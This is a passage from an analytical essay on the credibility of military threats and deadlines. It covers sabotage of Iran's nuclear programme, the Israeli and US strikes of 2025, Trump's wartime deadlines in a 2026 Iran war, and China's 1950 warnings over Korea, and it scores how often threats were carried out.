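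According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, early estimates put the delay at three to five years and later ones at a matter of months. A rough calculation supports the later estimates. If output is proportional to the number of working centrifuges, a plant that loses 12% of them for a year loses about six weeks of production. Cato says the plant lost a fifth of its centrifuges, which would raise the loss to about ten weeks. Neither figure includes the time Iranian engineers spent looking for the fault, but both are well short of the six months that Delaney's second premise requires.

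Output of low-enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing. Albright and his co-authors point out that it was still far below what the machines were designed to produce, so it might have grown faster without Stuxnet. Their institute later concluded, in a report quoted by Dawn, that the malware had slowed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of uranium. Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

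Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was "neither very effective nor well-timed" and may have helped Iran on balance. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises one reason, which is that the attack exposed weaknesses that Iran could then fix. That is plausible, but the programme's later growth is poor evidence for it, because Iran was already expanding Natanz before Stuxnet.

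### Killings and explosions

Stuxnet was part of a longer campaign. Iran blamed Israel for most of the later attacks, and Israel seldom confirmed or denied its role.

| Date | Attack | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | Bombers and gunmen killed five nuclear scientists. The last was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work | After Fakhrizadeh's death, parliament ordered enrichment to 20% and fewer inspections |
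| July 2020 | An explosion and fire wrecked much of a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz | Iran announced a replacement inside a nearby mountain |
| April 2021 | An explosion cut power to the underground halls at Natanz and damaged thousands of centrifuges, according to an Iranian lawmaker | Two days later Iran announced enrichment to 60% |

Nobody has a good estimate of how long the killings delayed the programme. The explosions did more measurable damage, but Iran responded by moving work underground, limiting what inspectors could see, and enriching uranium much closer to weapons grade.

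Sabotage may not have been the main reason for the higher enrichment. Trump had withdrawn from the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, and War on the Rocks describes the moves to 20% and 60% as an attempt to push Washington back into a deal. The timing suggests that both mattered. Iran was already looking for ways to pressure the United States, and the attack on Natanz probably affected when it next raised enrichment and by how much.

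Denying responsibility hid little from Iran, which quickly named culprits, but it made it easier for Iranian leaders to avoid a war, as Israel's silence had for Assad in 2007. The attacks proved that Israel could reach guarded sites and people, but it is less clear what Iran could learn from them about Israel's resolve. A government afraid to bomb Natanz would have had good reason to sabotage it instead, and the United States had joined the Stuxnet operation partly to avoid an air raid. In 2011 Jewish Journal's *With Stuxnet delaying Iran's bomb, is the urgency gone?* asked whether the malware had made an attack less pressing.

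Climbing an escalation ladder, which Delaney suggests can make a state's threats believable, works less well when the ladder goes from secret attacks to open ones. This is because a deniable attack carries little risk for the attacker, so it is weak evidence that the attacker would accept the losses of a war. About 15 years passed between Stuxnet and the first open attack on Natanz.

### Israel's threats of 2008 to 2012

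In June 2008 more than 100 Israeli aircraft flew an exercise to Greece and back. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, noted that the distance was 862 nautical miles and that Natanz was 860 from the Israeli airfield. He took the exercise as a signal that Israel could carry out a strike.

The signals became much stronger in 2011. Netanyahu ordered the army and the Mossad to be ready to attack within 15 days. His defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that within a year Iran's programme would enter a "zone of immunity", meaning it would be too well protected for Israel to destroy. In January 2012 Barak called off a joint exercise with the United States and refused to promise two weeks' notice of an attack. Leon Panetta, who had succeeded Gates, spoke of a "strong likelihood" that Israel would strike before June.

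Outsiders had been predicting a strike for years. Foreign Policy's *What's new in the latest speculation over Israel attacking Iran* (2012) covered three predictions that did not come true: earlier warnings about the autumn of 2009 and the spring of 2011, and a new article by the journalist Ronen Bergman, who expected an attack in 2012.

It is still uncertain whether Netanyahu and Barak were bluffing. In recordings that the Jewish Ledger described, Barak said that they had wanted to strike in 2010 and 2011 but other Israeli leaders had stopped them, and that a plan for 2012 had conflicted with a scheduled exercise with American forces. The military and intelligence chiefs unanimously opposed an attack, according to The Conversation's *How Israel's military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran*. But Barak had an interest in appearing to have been serious. Tamir Pardo, who led the Mossad at the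 time, suspected the order to prepare was a message to Washington, though he also thought no prime minister would give such an order merely as a drill.

*Restraining an Ally* argues that Washington was the main audience for Israel's threats. Netanyahu wanted the United States to impose much harsher sanctions and commit itself to using force. He got the sanctions, though William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, thought Obama would have imposed them without the Israeli campaign, perhaps a year later. American diplomats also used the prospect of an Israeli attack to persuade China, India and others to cooperate. Iran's oil exports eventually fell by 60%.

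The threat therefore had a large effect even though no one carried it out. It failed in its stated aim of stopping Iran from enriching uranium, but it influenced an ally that feared being dragged into a war.

### Two red lines

Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that fuels a bomb, and a weapon normally needs about 90%. By the time uranium reaches 20%, a plant has done about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, according to the Belfer Center's *Did Obama Best Bibi's Red Line?* (2013).

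At the United Nations on 27 September 2012, Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line just below the fuse. Israel would not let Iran collect enough uranium enriched to 20% for one weapon, roughly 250 kg. He expected Iran to reach this point "by next spring, at most by next summer", quoted in UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line' for action*. The speech committed him publicly to this limit, but it also removed the fear of an attack before the American election that November.

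Iran stayed just short of Israel's red line. By August 2013 it had produced more than 250 kg of the gas in total, but it kept turning some of it into powder for reactor fuel, The Express Tribune reported. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said Iran had crossed the line anyway. Netanyahu insisted it hadn't, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line*. Iran held 209.1 kg of the gas in January 2014, when an interim agreement halted production at this enrichment level, according to the Arms Control Association.

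Because the red line was precise, Iran knew what limit to stay under. Iran met the demand in the narrowest sense while its programme kept growing in other ways. The Forward's *Israel's Credibility on Line Over Iran Threats* warned in 2013 that Israel could lose credibility over both the line and the threat behind it.

The United States set its red line later than Israel did. Obama said that a nuclear-armed Iran was unacceptable and that he would take "no options off the table", and in March 2012 he added, "I don't bluff". He refused Netanyahu's request for a tighter limit with stated consequences. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2012 that most such statements were carefully worded to deter Iran and reassure allies without escalating too early. Barak privately wondered whether Obama was bluffing. Iran did not build a weapon, so Obama never had to show whether he would carry out the threat.

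The 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for strict limits on enrichment and closer inspection. Inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had cut its stockpile and capacity as promised, according to USIP's *Timeline*. Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon the limits one at a time, and by February 2021 it had stopped observing any of them.

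### How things looked in 2024

In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, said that Iran could probably produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), from JINSA, a Washington group that favours a tough policy on Iran, calculated that Iran could produce enough for eight bombs in a month. A finished weapon would have taken longer, but Iran was far past the point Netanyahu had marked on his cartoon.

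Israel had threatened for well over a decade, under several governments, to attack the enrichment plants, but it had let its own deadlines pass and still had not attacked them. It left them alone even when it and Iran fired directly at each other in April and October 2024. The United States had repeated under four presidents that all options were on the table.

An observer could easily have concluded that these threats were empty. One standard way to estimate the chance of an attack in the following year is to divide the number of past attacks plus one by the number of past years plus two. There were no attacks in the 12 years after Netanyahu's speech, so the estimate is 1/14, or about 7%.

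### The last estimates before the war

The main public American assessment before the war was *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared* (2025), which Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, delivered to a Senate committee on 25 March 2025. The intelligence agencies thought that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he had suspended in 2003. But Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was larger than any other state without nuclear weapons had ever held, and Iranians were discussing a bomb more openly than before.

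Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% then grew from 274.8 kg in early February to 408.6 kg at the end of May. By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to Norman's *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks* (2025). The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Inspectors could not establish whether material from those sites was still hidden.

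Meanwhile, Iran and the United States had been negotiating since 12 April, with Oman as mediator. Trump had given Iran about 60 days to make a deal and had said in March that there would be bombing if it refused. Fortune (2025) reported that the Omani foreign minister brought a new American proposal to Tehran on 31 May, but the two sides still disagreed over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. They planned a sixth round of talks for 15 June.

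On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran responded by announcing another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but the war began that morning.

### Whether Iran was building a weapon

Netanyahu justified the attack by saying that in recent months Iran had taken unprecedented "steps to weaponise this enriched uranium" (The Irish Times, 2025). Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025) reports that Israeli intelligence had intercepted proof that Iran had obtained parts for a trigger and was running successful experiments. It also cites an exiled Iranian opposition group's claim of a secret warhead project. Israel has not published enough of its evidence for outsiders to check, and the opposition group is not a neutral source.

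Public evidence also gave grounds for suspicion. Iran had worked on nuclear weapons before 2003 and had never fully explained that work. It was the only Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%, and it had no convincing civilian need for uranium enriched to that level.

Iran replied that the treaty does not ban 60% enrichment and that inspectors were monitoring all of its stockpile. The first point is correct but does not explain why Iran wanted the material. Israel's case suffered more from the doubts of American agencies, which saw some of the Israeli evidence before the war and were not persuaded that Iran had moved closer to deciding to build a weapon. Trump said that his intelligence community was "wrong". Gabbard then said that Iran could have a weapon within months, but this is a claim about Iran's capability and doesn't contradict the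 finding that it had not decided to build one.

Both sides could be partly right, since scientists can do research that shortens the time needed to build a bomb before their leaders order one. The timing suggests the new intelligence was only part of the reason for the attack. Monash Lens reports that Netanyahu approved the attack plan in November 2024, before most of the steps he later described as recent.

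Whether the attack was a false positive depends on whether the danger was an active effort to assemble a bomb or the ability to make one quickly. The public evidence does not show that such an effort existed, but Iran did have the ability, and inspectors had measured much of it.

### Twelve days in June

Israel's government decided on 9 June to attack, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Project?* (2025). At about three in the morning on 13 June, Israeli aircraft began hitting nuclear plants, missile sites and military leaders. The strikes killed several nuclear scientists and top Iranian commanders. Iranian leaders seem to have expected no attack before the next round of talks. Trump had publicly asked Netanyahu to wait, but afterwards he pointed out that it was day 61 and his 60-day deadline had passed.

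Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel over the following days and killed about 30 people. Israeli attacks killed about 1,000 people in Iran, by the Iranian government's count.

Israel could not destroy the enrichment plant at Fordow alone. The plant lies some 80 to 90 metres under a mountain, and only the United States had bombs that might reach it and aircraft to carry them. Barak had been right about Fordow when he warned of a zone of immunity, but Israel still attacked the rest of the programme. On 17 June Trump demanded Iran's "unconditional surrender". Khamenei answered the next day that American intervention would bring "irreparable damage". On 19 June the White House announced that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the war.

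The United States attacked a little over two days after Trump announced on 19 June that he would decide within two weeks. Early on 22 June, Iranian time, American bombers dropped 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Whether or not Trump had already decided on the 19th, anyone in Tehran who read the announcement as two weeks of safety was mistaken, because it set only the latest date for a decision.

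On 23 June Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning, and nobody died. Trump announced a ceasefire that evening, and it took hold on 24 June.

| Threat | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2011–12: stop the programme or face an attack, perhaps within months | Iran continued and Israel did not attack | Not carried out |
| Netanyahu, 2012: do not collect one bomb's worth of 20% uranium | Iran stayed below the line until after the 2015 agreement collapsed. Israel attacked in 2025 | Obeyed at first, later carried out after a long delay |
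| Obama, 2012: do not acquire a nuclear weapon | Iran did not build one | Not tested |
| Trump, spring 2025: make a deal within about 60 days or face bombing | There was no deal. Israel attacked on day 61 and the United States nine days later | Carried out, at first by an ally |
| Khamenei, 18 June 2025: "irreparable damage" if the United States joins the war | Iran attacked one base after giving warning | Partial |

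Whether Netanyahu followed through on his threat depends on how much time we allow, because he acted more than a year after Iran crossed his red line. Trump's threat is easier to score because he set a deadline in advance.

### The damage and the missing uranium

Trump said that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. Others were less sure.

| Source | Assessment |
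|---|---|
| Leaked early report by the Defense Intelligence Agency | Damaged but not destroyed, with a delay of a few months |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | A delay of around two years |
| Israeli intelligence | Sites damaged, programme not destroyed |
| Iran | At first "quite superficial" damage, later "significant and serious" |

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), completed in September, relied on satellite images because inspectors could not visit. Before the war, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in three plants. The agency expected very significant damage at Fordow and found signs of direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz. The attacks also destroyed or hit several workshops that made centrifuge parts, which would slow any attempt to rebuild.

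The fate of the uranium was much less clear. The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg enriched to 60% on the day the war began. That day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials", and Iran later said that it had moved material out before the American strikes. On 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors had still not verified the uranium in November 2026, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

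The estimates of the delay partly measure different things. Rebuilding an industry of 20,000 centrifuges could take years, but Iran would need a far smaller plant to finish enriching uranium already at 60%, if it had kept that uranium and enough working centrifuges. Bombing a known plant cannot destroy material that has already been moved out of it, as was also the case with North Korea's plutonium.

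The strikes meet Delaney's six-month test under the Pentagon's estimate but not under the leaked report's. Later evidence favours the Pentagon's estimate, at least for enrichment. In March 2026, Time (2026) described an American intelligence assessment that Iran had not rebuilt its enrichment capacity. The attack also had a drawback that none of these estimates include. Inspectors knew roughly how much uranium Iran had and where it was before 13 June, but not afterwards.

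### Why the quiet years misled

Several of the reasons for Israel's earlier restraint had disappeared by 2025. Israel had long feared that Hamas, Hezbollah and Syria would retaliate on Iran's behalf, but its wars after the Hamas attack of October 2023 had badly weakened Hamas and Hezbollah, and Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024. Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025) reported that two Israeli strikes on Iran in 2024 had also served as practice and had damaged Iran's air defences.

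According to The Jerusalem Post, Netanyahu was among the most hesitant Israeli leaders about using force in October 2023 but became the leading hawk over the following year. His security chiefs had blocked a strike on Iran in 2012, but he overcame their doubts in 2025. Obama had worked hard to prevent an Israeli strike, whereas Trump asked for a delay and then joined in. Iran had meanwhile raised its uranium enrichment from 20% to 60%, which made waiting look more dangerous.

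The 7% estimate assumed that each year was much like the last. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that an attack needs four things: a willing prime minister, agreement from the generals, American consent and bearable retaliation. If each has an even chance of being present in any year, independently of the others, the chance of all four is about 6%, and a dozen quiet years would be unsurprising. Once three are in place, the chance rises to 50%, but the rise would not be visible in the record of quiet years. Asking why Israel had not attacked, and whether those reasons still held, would have given a much better forecast than counting the years.

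Iran's own strategy may have added to the danger. It had come close to a bomb without building one, partly to gain leverage and deter attacks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that this strategy failed in June 2025, though not inevitably. Iran was a few weeks from having enough uranium for a bomb, which gave Israel a reason to strike while Iran still had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with.

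## The 2026 war with Iran and its deadlines

Eight months after the ceasefire of June 2025, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a war that was still going on in early December 2026. Trump had given Iran about ten days to make a deal but attacked before the deadline. During the war he repeatedly threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and other energy infrastructure, but postponed or called off the attacks.

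### From the protests to the attack

Large protests broke out in Iran in late December 2025. In January Trump warned that the United States would come to the protesters' rescue if the government killed them, according to PolitiFact's *Trump’s top 5 contradictions about the Iran war* (2026). Security forces killed thousands of people, most of them around 8 and 10 January. On 13 January Trump told Iranians that help was "on its way", but the United States did not attack for more than six weeks. When it did, he cited the killings as one reason among several, so this threat was at best carried out late.

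By then Trump's main demand concerned Iran's nuclear programme. The United States assembled its largest force in the region since the invasion of Iraq, and on 28 January he warned that without a deal "the next attack will be far worse" than the one in 2025. Talks began on 6 February with Oman as mediator. Around 20 February Trump said the world would find out within about ten days whether there would be a deal.

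On 27 February the Omani foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, announced a breakthrough. He said Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium, to dilute what it had, and to accept full inspection. But the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Iran had insisted on its right to enrich and rejected an American proposal to stop enriching altogether. Diplomats who knew about the talks said Witkoff had misunderstood the offer.

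Trump ordered the attack that afternoon. The bombing began the next morning, 28 February, a day or two before the ten days were up and two days before the next planned talks. If al-Busaidi's account is right, Iran had conceded a great deal and was attacked anyway. As with Iraq in 2003, that would leave less reason to comply with later threats, even believable ones.

### What each side expected

Iran's leaders took the threat seriously. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reportedly moved into a bunker in January. Iranian forces dispersed their aircraft and moved missile launchers. In mid-February Iran exported oil at three times the normal rate, apparently to get it out before a war.

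Yet senior officials were still meeting in person on the morning of 28 February. The opening strikes hit three such gatherings within half a minute and killed Khamenei. The attackers had tried to convince Iran that no attack was imminent. Israel's top general, for example, had his official car driven home the night before so that satellite images would not show a busy headquarters.

The most likely explanation is that Iranian leaders believed the threat but did not expect an attack while more talks were scheduled. They had apparently made the same mistake in June 2025. The evidence for this is indirect, and many of the people who could have confirmed it are dead.

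Washington also misjudged a threat. In early February Khamenei warned that an American attack would start a "regional war". Netanyahu reportedly assured Trump on 11 February that Iran would be too weak to hit American interests in the Gulf or close the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for the region's oil exports. Within hours of the attack, Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at countries across the Gulf, and shipping through the strait soon almost stopped. If Trump believed Netanyahu, this was a false negative by the attacker, who dismissed a threat that turned out to be real.

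### The wartime threats

ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026) lists seven threats that Trump made between 21 March and 1 August but did not carry out. An earlier CNN analysis counted at least five deadlines. The table below combines the ABC list with AP's (2026) record of each announced halt and what followed, and adds the threat that preceded the war.

| Threat made | Demand and threatened attack | What Iran did | What happened |
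|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 February | Make a nuclear deal within ten days or face an attack | Negotiated and, according to Oman, made large concessions | The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February |
| 21 March | Reopen the strait within 48 hours or lose its power plants | Refused at first. On 7 April it accepted a two-week ceasefire and agreed to reopen the strait | Trump moved the deadline to 28 March, 6 April and 7 April, then called off the attack |
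| 21 April | Agree on a settlement before the ceasefire ends or face bombing | Did not produce the proposal Trump wanted | Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely |
| 17 May | Make a deal quickly or face a large-scale assault | Kept negotiating | Trump put off the assault the next day. Smaller strikes resumed by 27 May |
| 11 June | Settle, or face heavy strikes that night and later lose Kharg Island, its main oil port | Signed an interim agreement on 17 June | Trump called off the strikes within hours |
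| 17 June | Keep to the interim agreement and settle the rest in 60 days, or face renewed bombing | Attacked commercial ships in early July | The United States resumed strikes on 7 July |
| 23 July | Accept a deal or face an attack "bigger than ever before" | Wanted to meet, according to Trump | Trump had paused all strikes by 27 July |
| 31 July | Negotiate seriously or face strikes on energy infrastructure | Denied asking for a delay | Trump called off the attack on 1 August |

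Sources disagree on some details. The National's *Trump's Iran U-turns feed 'Taco' narrative* (2026) dates the Kharg threat to 14 June. It also lists Trump's speech of 1 April, in which he promised to bomb Iran "back to the Stone Age", as a threat not followed by an attack. But the war was at its height, and the next day American aircraft destroyed a major bridge near Tehran and reportedly killed eight people.

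Almost all the wartime threats were compellent, since Trump wanted Iran to reopen a strait it had closed or to sign an agreement it had refused. Most were also threats of punishment. Destroying power plants would have hurt Iran to pressure its leaders into reopening the strait, but would not have reopened it by force.

### How the count changes the rate

The ABC list can't show how often Trump carried out his threats, because it includes only those he did not carry out. The table of threats above allows a fairer count, although the result still depends on what counts as one threat.

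| Counting rule | Carried out | Threats | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ABC list | 0 | 7 | 0% |
| Every new threat or deadline counts | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Each demand counts once | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Each demand counts once, leaving out the two that led to an agreement | 2 | 3 | 67% |

The second row counts the power-plant threat of 21 March four times, once for each deadline. The third row counts that threat once, the threats of 21 April, 17 May and 11 June together as one demand for a settlement, and the two threats from late July as another. The last row leaves out the demands that ended in the April ceasefire and the June agreement, on the grounds that Iran obeyed them at least on paper. This is generous to Trump, since Iran was still blocking most ships days after it had agreed to reopen the strait.

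One of the two threats scored as carried out is debatable. When Trump signed the June agreement, he said he would go back to "dropping bombs" if he did not like it, which is not a precise demand. Excluding this threat lowers the rates in the second and third rows to 10% and 25%. Keeping it and adding the naval blockade of Iranian ports, which Trump announced on 12 April and began the next day, raises them to 25% and 50%.

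Each demand should probably count as one threat, because postponing its deadline leaves the original threat unresolved and does not create a new one. But the extensions still matter to a target deciding how seriously to take the next deadline. By 7 April, three deadlines for the threatened destruction of Iran's power plants had already passed.

These rates don't measure how often the United States used force after calling off a larger attack. AP found that the halts rarely lasted, so Iran could not safely take a cancellation to mean that no attack was coming. American forces hit Iranian tankers 17 days after Trump extended the ceasefire in April, and struck again within nine days of his announcement on 18 May. They resumed bombing two days after the pause of 27 July.

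### From August to December

Fighting slowed in August, and the 60 days allowed by the June agreement ran out without a settlement. In early September the two sides began attacking each other again. On 8 October Trump said there would be no strikes before the midterm elections of 3 November. American forces did hit Qeshm Island in the strait on 2 November, but the strikes were small and an official called them defensive.

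After the election, Trump's position changed every week or two. He called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). On 22 November he said he was inclined to resume strikes in the new year if there was no deal (JNS, *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached*, 2026). On 1 December he said the United States no longer needed an agreement (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026).

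Three days later he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its own strikes once it had a new government. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that the blockade had by then turned back 163 ships, and that Iran refused to reopen the strait until Washington met all seven of Iran's conditions. The counts above exclude the new-year threat because its outcome is not yet known.

### Why Trump postponed the attacks

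Trump started the war and bombed Iran for 13 days in a row in July, so his critics' label "Taco", short for "Trump always chickens out", is hard to defend as a general description. The critics could still be right that he was bluffing about the particular attack he kept threatening, the destruction of Iran's power supply.

AP's *Iran déjà vu* (2026) traces the pattern to a bargaining style that Trump learned in the New York property business, where he used pressure and chaos to get negotiations moving. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a threat is a bluff, because a negotiator calls off the attack when talks resume whether or not he would have carried it out. The threats of 7 April and 11 June each came just before an agreement, but both agreements broke down.

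When Trump postponed a deadline, he usually said he was responding to progress or to a request. Iran did make real concessions in April and June. His explanation is much weaker for August, when, as Gulf News' *Trump's shifting Iran war rhetoric, in his own words* notes, Iranian state media denied that Iran had asked him to hold off. Gulf governments probably did ask. On 18 March, after Israel bombed Iran's largest gas field, Iran had hit the world's biggest liquefied natural gas plant, in Qatar, and those governments had good reason to expect the same if the United States destroyed Iran's power plants. Gulf requests explain the later postponements better than the first ones, since several Gulf states were reportedly urging Trump to continue the war in late March.

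Munitions shortages also explain what happened in the summer better than what happened in the spring. By July the United States had used about 65% of the 2,330 Patriot interceptors it had when the war began. By early August it had reportedly used about 80% of the interceptors for THAAD, its other main missile defence system in the region. A large US attack would have brought a large Iranian response, with fewer interceptors left to stop it. The shortage was reportedly one reason Trump called off one major attack.

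The threats may also have been too large to believe. On 7 April Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight", about a country of some 90 million people. Attacking power plants that civilians depend on, which many lawyers consider a war crime, would also have invited retaliation against the whole region's energy supply. As an invented example, suppose giving in would do Iran 10 units of damage. If Iran thinks a threat to do 30 units of damage is 50% likely to be carried out, the expected damage from refusing is 15 units, so it should give in. If it thinks a threat to do 200 units is only 3% likely to be carried out, the expected damage is 6 units, so it should refuse.

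The damage Iran could do in retaliation explains more of the postponements than any other factor, though not all of them. It explains why Trump ordered many smaller strikes but never the attack on the power grid, and it helps explain why he was more willing to start the war than to escalate it. In February Netanyahu dismissed forecasts that Iran could close the strait. By late March Iran had shown that it could, and fuel prices were rising around the world as a result.

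The attacks of June 2025 and February 2026 also had the advantage of surprise. Both began while negotiators were preparing to meet, and both caught senior Iranians exposed. A threat to bomb power plants at eight o'clock on a named evening gives up that advantage. Surprise matters less for hitting power plants than for killing leaders, because power plants can't be moved, but a public deadline still gives the threatened country time to prepare its retaliation.

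Military preparations were a somewhat better warning than Trump's words, given the size of the build-up before 28 February. But they were also unreliable: in October the United States began sending about 9,000 more troops to the region, and no major offensive had followed by early December.

### The nuclear programme

American and Israeli aircraft hit the enrichment site at Natanz again in March, along with a heavy-water complex, a uranium-processing plant and what Israel said was a secret weapons site. On 1 April Netanyahu said that Iran could no longer produce nuclear weapons. But Iran had not rebuilt its enrichment capacity after 2025, so it is unclear how much further delay these strikes caused.

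They also left the problem of the missing uranium unsolved. Just before the war, Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections had become legally untenable. The interim agreement in June might have settled the matter. Iran said the draft committed it never to acquire a nuclear weapon and allowed it to dilute the stockpile inside the country. But the agreement collapsed within a month, and in late October Iran called its nuclear policy unchangeable.

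The attack also killed Khamenei, who, according to American intelligence, had kept the weapons programme suspended. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. It is not publicly known whether Mojtaba is more willing than his father to build a bomb, but the war gave him a strong reason to want one.

### What the war cost the attackers

By November the Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion. That figure excluded repairs to American bases in the region, which officials expected to cost at least another $5 billion. The Pentagon had acknowledged 23 American military deaths by late October. Iranian attacks damaged 274 structures at 24 bases in the first six months, according to an analysis of satellite images. In early December oil still cost over 30% more than before the war.

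Trump's party also lost both houses of Congress. "The reason we lost is the war," Vice President JD Vance posted the next day, as quoted in JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026). Trump called the post accurate but said he would do it again. Voters seem to have punished him mainly for carrying out a threat, which is the reverse of an audience cost, and they might have punished Obama in the same way for bombing Syria.

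Iranians suffered far more. A UN-commissioned fact-finding panel found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes on the first day. One strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The White House rejected the panel's findings.

### Venezuela and Greenland

Trump made two other prominent threats in the months before the war. He sent a fleet to the Caribbean and pressed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to leave power. On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, captured Maduro and flew him to New York. CBS News reported that in December Trump was still boasting that he had won the war with Venezuela "in one day".

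He also demanded Greenland from Denmark, refused for a time to rule out force, and threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him. On 21 January he ruled out force and dropped the tariff threat after talks with the head of NATO, without getting the island.

The apparent risks of acting explain these outcomes better than a general habit of bluffing. Venezuela could do little to hit back, while seizing Greenland would have meant attacking a NATO ally. North Korea, which Trump threatened in 2017 but did not attack, could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. In February 2026 Trump may have seen Iran as closer to Venezuela, since Netanyahu was predicting a war of a few weeks. After Iran closed the strait, attacking it looked riskier, as attacking North Korea had.

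## Warnings from China and Russia, 1950 to the present

Washington discounted Khamenei's February 2026 warning of a regional war, with serious consequences. In October 1950, most American leaders had also doubted China's warning that it would fight if American troops entered North Korea, and within two months their forces were retreating. China and Russia are the states most likely to threaten an American AI project, so it matters whether outsiders can tell their serious warnings from their empty ones.

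### Korea, autumn 1950

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by late September American-led United Nations forces had driven it back. The Truman administration then had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, where the war had begun, or continue north and unify Korea by force.

China's warnings became more pointed as the decision on crossing the 38th parallel approached. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, traces them through American archives. In early September the American consul general in Hong Kong reported that Premier Zhou Enlai had threatened to fight UN forces outside China if they neared the Yalu River, on its border with Korea. Later that month China's chief of staff said his country would resist American aggression. On 27 September President Harry Truman authorised his commander, General Douglas MacArthur, to cross the parallel anyway.

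Zhou summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, on the night of 2 October and gave him a warning, which the acting American secretary of state passed on to his embassies. According to *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950), Zhou said China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did.

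Zhou's own words were less exact. In the Chinese text of the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), he says that if American troops cross the 38th parallel, China will *guan*, which means to take charge of something or see to it. He does not explicitly exempt South Koreans. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within 12 hours, but his cable would need 18 to have any effect. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

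American officials disagreed about the warning. The ambassador in Moscow called it a "ploy", and the CIA thought India too biased to trust. But the State Department's China office, headed by Edmund Clubb, wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on north-east Asia, thought it was probably a bluff but suggested sending only South Korean troops north in case it was not.

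Johnson's advice made sense even for someone who shared his doubts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending American troops north gains 20 if China stays out and loses 200 if China fights. Sending them is then worthwhile only if the chance that China fights is below about 9%. In its estimate of 12 October, which LAist quotes, the CIA judged full-scale intervention "not probable in 1950" unless Moscow had decided on global war. "Not probable" could easily mean more than 9%.

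Ovodenko finds that even the doubters grew more worried as the warnings accumulated, but still concluded that China would stay out because of their assumptions about Beijing. Most thought Moscow controlled Chinese policy, so they took Soviet restraint as a sign that China would hold back too. Many also believed China had missed its best moment to intervene, when UN forces were pinned in a corner of South Korea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought a Chinese attack would be "sheer madness", and that he and Truman had made it clear they meant China no harm. Yariv made a similar mistake about Egypt and Syria in 1967.

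On 15 October MacArthur told Truman that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 troops across the Yalu, and that UN forces would slaughter them. Within four days China began sending in more than 300,000 troops. Even after American intelligence had identified parts of five Chinese divisions in Korea, the army chief of staff, General J. Lawton Collins, thought the crossings might be a face-saving gesture, according to Korean War Online. On 25 November China began a huge offensive that drove the UN forces out of North Korea.

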